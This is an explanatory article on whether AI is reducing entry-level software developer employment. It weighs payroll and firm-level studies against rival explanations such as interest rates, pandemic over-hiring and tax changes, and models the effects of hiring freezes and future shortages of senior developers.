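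Software developers are in the most exposed group. Sivan's newsletter summary of the 2025 version of the paper gives a 20 percent fall in employment for developers aged 22 to 25 from October 2022 to July 2025. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which tracks the same payroll data, still showed large declines at that age, modest declines for slightly older developers and growth for the rest. The 20 percent figure may be out of date, though Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) still quoted it in October.

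The headline figure for all exposed occupations has risen with each update, but part of the increase comes from a change of method.

| Version | Data up to | Headline shortfall | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Within each firm |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Within each firm |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | Across all firms |

By the latest method, the shortfall was already 15 percent in July 2025, so it grew by about 4 percentage points over the next 11 months.

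The 13 percent estimate in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's original *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) controls for anything that affects a whole firm. If an insurer loses customers and hires fewer young programmers and fewer young maintenance workers, comparing the two groups cancels out that loss. These within-firm estimates have since weakened. The researchers improved their matching of job titles to occupations and repeated one of the 2025 tests on data up to June 2026. The estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 11 percent to 5 percent, which could be due to chance. The decline in the next most exposed fifth held up at about 12 percent. The paper reports these results in an appendix, but the 19 percent headline figure doesn't reflect them.

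ADP's clients also aren't typical employers. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young workers in the most exposed occupations fell behind those in the least exposed by only about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources are much closer for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data, which makes the result more convincing for software than for the whole economy.

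Such gaps can also exaggerate job losses. Suppose an exposed and an unexposed occupation each employ 100 young people, and five of them move from exposed to unexposed work. Employment falls 5% in the first occupation and rises 5% in the second, a gap of 10 percentage points, though nobody is out of work.

Even the 20 percent fall in employment among young developers affects few people relative to the national workforce. The country had about 2.1 million developers in late 2022. If 7.4 percent of them were aged 22 to 25, as in ADP's sample of all workers, a fifth of that group is about 31,000 people. If all of them had stayed unemployed, the national unemployment rate would be 0.02 percentage points higher. The fall is also much smaller than the loss of half of entry-level office jobs that Amodei warned about.

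### Fewer hires, not more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers have been leaving or losing their jobs less often since 2022 in both the most and least exposed occupations, while a gap in hiring has opened between the two groups.

The declines are also largest where people use AI to automate work. The researchers used data on Claude conversations to score occupations by how often people hand over whole tasks. An occupation one standard deviation above average on that score had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among workers aged 22 to 25 and 4 points lower among those aged 26 to 30. Older workers saw little effect. Occupations where Claude mostly assists people showed no such pattern. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations also fell most in the states that use Claude most, by about 19 percent.

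These scores describe occupations and don't show whether a particular employer uses AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) studies individual firms, using LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They made up only 3.7 percent of the firms but employed about 16 percent of the workers.

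From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI as at other firms. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was down about 9 percent relative to the other firms. Senior employment at adopters kept rising on its earlier trend. The junior losses were concentrated in occupations exposed to AI, and adopters' ads for junior jobs increasingly left out tasks that AI can do. Graduates of mid-ranking universities did worse than graduates of the most or least prestigious ones.

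Hosseini and Lichtinger then examined hires, departures and promotions separately. Adopters hired far fewer juniors, but the juniors they already had became less likely to leave, which offset part of the effect. Promotions rose only slightly. Reduced hiring therefore accounted for most of the decline in junior jobs.

Firms that adopt AI differ from firms that don't, so something else could have caused the decline. To reduce that risk, the study also compares juniors with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, and again finds a decline of about 9 percent. The timing is harder to explain, because the decline began in early 2023, when few companies could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon. Their data can't test this, but if they are right and firms expected too much of AI, some junior hiring should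 come back.

### How a firm can shrink without dismissing anyone

Suppose a software firm has 100 developers and 10 leave each year. AI raises each developer's output by 30 percent, prices fall in proportion, and the demand elasticity is 0.5, so customers buy 14 percent more software. The firm now needs 1.14 / 1.30 of its old workforce, or about 88 developers. It can shrink to that size without dismissing anyone if it stops hiring for just over a year. After that, it hires about nine people a year to replace those who leave.

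Narayanan explains that firms would rather do this than fire people because dismissals cost money, damage morale and remove people who know how the company works. Firms need that knowledge to use AI well.

How long the freeze lasts depends on the elasticity and on how much AI helps.

| Demand elasticity | Developers needed, output per person up 30% | Hiring freeze | Developers needed, output per person doubled | Hiring freeze |
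|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 2.3 years | 50 | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 88 | 1.2 years | 71 | 2.9 years |
| 1 | 100 | None | 100 | None |
| 1.5 | 114 | None | 141 | None |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the firm hires 14 or 41 extra developers. When demand is less elastic, a hiring freeze works well for a 30 percent gain but badly for a sudden doubling, because few managers would wait almost three years for 29 unneeded people to leave. Freezes also take longer if every software firm stops hiring, because developers then have no other software firm to move to, and perhaps only five leave each year instead of 10. The freeze in the second row would then last two and a half years instead of 1.2, and managers would be more tempted to lay people off.

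A hiring freeze reduces the number of young developers by a larger percentage than the number of older ones, even if the firm doesn't discriminate by age. Suppose the firm normally hires 10 developers a year, four of them graduates aged 22 and six of them experienced, and no graduate leaves before turning 26. The firm then has 16 developers under 26 and 84 older ones. After a year without hiring, four of the young developers have turned 26, so 12 remain, a fall of 25 percent. The older group has lost 10 people and gained those four, so it falls from 84 to 78, or 7 percent.

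*Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that a general hiring slump can look as if AI were replacing junior staff. This is a serious problem for studies that compare age groups, but a one-year freeze doesn't produce a shortfall that keeps growing. It leaves the firm with 12 young developers for four years, after which the number returns to 16. The shortfall in the payroll data was still growing in 2026, so an old hiring freeze can't be the whole explanation, and hiring of young people in exposed jobs must have stayed weak.

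Employers may also have reason to cut junior hiring in particular, because beginners often fix small bugs and write routine code, which AI now does well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained through practice, such as how a company's old systems behave. Their evidence is tentative, because the link between textbook knowledge and slower entry-level growth disappears once they adjust for the share of workers in an occupation who have degrees.

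Training is another reason firms may hire fewer new graduates. Suppose a graduate costs $120,000 a year and at first produces work worth $90,000. The firm loses $30,000 in the first year and expects to earn it back later. If AI can do half of that work for almost nothing, the graduate adds only $45,000 and the first-year loss rises to $75,000. The firm will accept that loss only if it expects the graduate to stay and become much more valuable than AI.

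### Rival explanations

Iscenko and Curto Millet, both economists at Google, blame interest rates. Job ads in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. Almost half of the fall among young software developers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, though companies had only been able to build ChatGPT's model into their own software since March. Ads for junior and senior jobs in exposed occupations also fell roughly in parallel, which is hard to reconcile with AI replacing mainly juniors. Google sells AI and benefits from a reassuring conclusion, but the dates can be checked independently.

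Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. But they conceded part of the point about timing. When they control for each firm's overall employment, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they think other factors at least partly caused the earlier decline.

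The August 2026 paper tests several explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how far employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
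| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points |

Interest rates make no difference in this analysis, but its measure of sensitivity to them comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. It could miss software start-ups that stop hiring because investors have become cautious. In a different test, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that junior employment responds no more to surprise changes in interest rates at firms that adopt AI than at other firms. The gap in junior employment between the two groups also kept growing after rates stopped rising and began to fall. Interest rates probably explain much of the slump in 2022 and 2023 but less of what has happened since.

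Adjusting for education halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI is best at work that requires a degree, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's real effect, and there isn't enough data to tell which explanation is right.

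#### Pandemic over-hiring

Software had a bigger boom and bust than any other field. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025) shows that job ads for developers more than doubled during the boom, then fell to 35 percent below their February 2020 level by February 2025. An Indeed economist quoted by CIO Dive attributed part of the weakness in tech hiring to earlier overstaffing.

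Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether occupations exposed to AI were only losing jobs they had gained during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and returned to its pre-pandemic level around November 2022. It then fell by about 17 points more, which over-hiring during the pandemic can't easily explain.

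Leaving out computer occupations barely changes the result either. This is good evidence that the software bust didn't create the wider pattern, but a test that excludes software workers can't show what caused the fall in software jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the drop among young developers to "various factors".

#### Taxes on research spending

From 2022, US companies had to spread the tax deduction for research costs, including developers' salaries, over five years. For example, a start-up with $1 million in sales and $1 million in developer salaries would previously have had no taxable profit. Under the new rule, it could deduct only $100,000 of those salaries in the first year, because the five-year period began halfway through the year. It would owe 21 percent tax on the remaining $900,000, or $189,000, despite making no profit.

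This could have reduced hiring, though studies have found conflicting evidence on whether companies cut their research spending. The rule treats junior and senior salaries alike, so it could explain the age gap only by slowing hiring in general. The shortfall among young workers kept growing in the year after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but companies may need longer than that to respond.

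*AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026), a study by two Federal Reserve economists, tests the tax rule's role more directly. The rule should have mattered most in software and other industries that employ many coders, and growth in coding jobs did slow about three times as much there as elsewhere. But once the researchers adjusted for each industry's overall growth, the slowdown was similar in both groups, which suggests that the tax rule isn't the whole explanation.

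#### Offshoring and remote work

A company that learned to manage developers remotely during the pandemic may now hire them abroad for less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers in exposed occupations did worse even in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller. Offshoring can't fully explain the results for those jobs, but it may matter more in software because developers can work from almost anywhere.

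Studies disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and reduced junior hiring. Researchers using online profiles and job ads found that the link weakened sharply once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated that analysis with payroll data, AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring and remote work mostly did not. The answer seems to depend on the data, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either result.

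#### A weak job market for everyone

*It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) argues that slow hiring hurts new entrants first because they depend on companies creating openings. This would explain trouble for young people in general, but not why those in occupations exposed to AI did so much worse than others of the same age. A partial explanation is that exposed jobs more often require a degree, so people enter them later and a hiring slump reduces employment among 22-to-25-year-olds more. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which suggests that late entry isn't the main cause.

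Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom probably started the fall in software hiring, and AI has probably prolonged it since about 2024. How much of the 20 percent decline is due to AI is unknown.

### Developer jobs in 2026

The total number of developers has grown by more than 400,000 since ChatGPT's launch, according to Bessen (2026) in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*. Output per developer grew by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, up from 3.9 percent in the two decades before, but software output grew faster, by about 9.3 percent a year. Bessen concludes that demand for software is elastic enough for better tools to create jobs, as they have for decades.

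If lower prices explained all of that growth in output, the elasticity would be about 1.5, and the firm in the example would be hiring. That estimate is probably too high, because companies would have bought more software even at constant prices as they moved more of their business online. Bessen also warns that the software market could eventually become saturated, as the cloth market did.

Crane and Soto looked at a wider group of about 5.7 million people in jobs that involve a lot of coding, including programmers, web developers and database administrators. The group grew by almost 5 percent a year before ChatGPT and about 1 percent a year afterward.

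To check whether this was only because tech companies had stopped growing, Crane and Soto estimate how many coders there would be if each industry had kept the same share of coders on its staff. If employment at banks rises by 2 percent, for example, their number of coders should also rise by 2 percent. Since ChatGPT's release, actual growth has fallen further behind this benchmark, by about 3 percentage points a year. Over three years, that amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs. Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs, since many of the people who might have filled them would have found other work.

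The estimate is also fragile. When the researchers changed which occupations count as coding, about half of the results lost statistical significance. Statistical testing dates a sudden change to June 2022, before ChatGPT's release, although the gap widened most from mid-2024. Even the count of developers depends on the source. ADP Research found fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, while household survey figures show strong growth over the same period.

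Software job ads have recovered part of their losses. FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States* (2026) shows them 28 percent below their February 2020 level on May 1, 2026, and Indeed Hiring Lab gives a similar figure for June. According to DoNews' *AI兴起推动美国高级软件开发岗增长15%* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Indeed's data, ads for developers have risen almost 15 percent since Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, while job ads overall fell 7 percent. Senior jobs accounted for 71 percent of the growth in the year to May 2026, so beginners gained little from the recovery.

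Growth in demand for engineers may already be over. In November, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported that demand "has stalled". But its figures cover tech companies, and more than half of coders work in industries where coders are less than a tenth of the staff.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of developers to grow by 10 percent from 2025 to 2035, or about 175,000 jobs, according to DoNews. That is 17,500 a year, while Bessen counts growth of more than 120,000 a year since ChatGPT's release. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the projection implies only about 1.75 million developers in 2025. Still, the projection is for slow growth, and most openings would come from people leaving. If a tenth of developers leave the occupation each year, replacing them takes 175,000 hires annually, ten times the number needed for growth. Beginners' prospects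 therefore depend much more on whether companies replace leavers with graduates than on the projected growth.

Unemployment figures for computing graduates are published after a delay. The New York Fed's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* reports 2023 unemployment rates of 6.1 percent in computer science and 7.5 percent in computer engineering. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite a later rate of 4.8 percent for recent graduates in all subjects. Computing graduates were thus already struggling in 2023, too early for AI to have been the main reason. Newer figures would be more informative, but they would still count graduates who gave up on software and took other work as employed.

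### What one engineer can do with AI agents

Some projects suggest that companies could soon need far fewer developers. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, rewrote the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer led most of the work with a team's support. The engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and estimated that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

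If that team had been eight people working for 18 months, the work would have taken 12 person-years. Suppose the new version took one person-year, including the supporting team's time. Output per person would then be 12 times as high. If output per person rose that much across all software work and the elasticity were 0.5, the firm in the example would need only 29 of its 100 developers. Waiting for the other 71 to leave would take seven years, so the firm would almost certainly lay people off.

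Most software work differs from these rewrites. A rewrite copies an existing program, so the old version shows exactly what the new one should do, and AI agents can test their work against it. Developers usually have to find out what customers want, and the customers often don't know. People are also more likely to write about a rewrite that succeeded than one they abandoned. Bessen's figures show output per developer growing by 6 percent a year across the industry, though the figures end before the 2026 rewrites.

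A single project can't show total demand either. If GitHub would never have paid a team to spend two years on this rewrite, AI replaced nobody, and the company got a rewrite it would otherwise have gone without. Cheap rewrites may also lead companies to fix thousands of old systems they would otherwise have left alone, and someone has to supervise each one. Measuring the effect on jobs would require counting how many more projects companies start when the cost falls, as well as the hours they save on each.

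### Where senior developers will come from

Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in fall 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, enrollment in the field fell 18 percent at the undergraduate level and 27 percent at the graduate level, while total undergraduate enrollment across all fields rose slightly in 2026. Press coverage attributes the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level jobs, but some students may be reacting to the tech layoffs of 2022 and 2023, or to tuition and visa rules.

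Most students who avoided computing in fall 2026 would have graduated around 2030, so today's job market will affect the number of new developers for years. Fewer graduates will then compete for each entry-level job, which should lower their unemployment rate even if hiring doesn't recover. The smaller number of graduates will also make the payroll data harder to interpret. So far, a fall in the number of young developers has mostly meant that companies wanted fewer, since job ads fell too. By 2029, it could also mean that fewer people trained for the work.

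The effect on senior staff takes longer to appear. If companies hire 30 percent fewer graduates for five years and careers last 40 years, the workforce would eventually have 5/40 × 30 percent, or just under 4 percent, fewer developers than it otherwise would. The whole loss would fall on one five-year age group, so in the mid-2030s companies looking for developers with about ten years of experience would find 30 percent fewer of them. They could promote people sooner, recruit abroad or retrain workers from other fields, and would probably have to pay more.

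No single company has much reason to prevent this. A company that trains a graduate at a loss may lose that person to a rival as soon as the training pays off, so each would rather let others do the training. Before AI, beginners did enough useful work to cover much of their cost, which kept the problem manageable. As AI takes over that work, employers bear more of the cost of training.

Whether fewer senior developers means a shortage depends on how capable AI becomes. If agents can design large systems and catch their own mistakes by the mid-2030s, companies may need far fewer senior developers. If companies still need people who can tell when the AI is wrong, that skill will be scarce, because people have mostly learned it by doing the junior work that AI now does.
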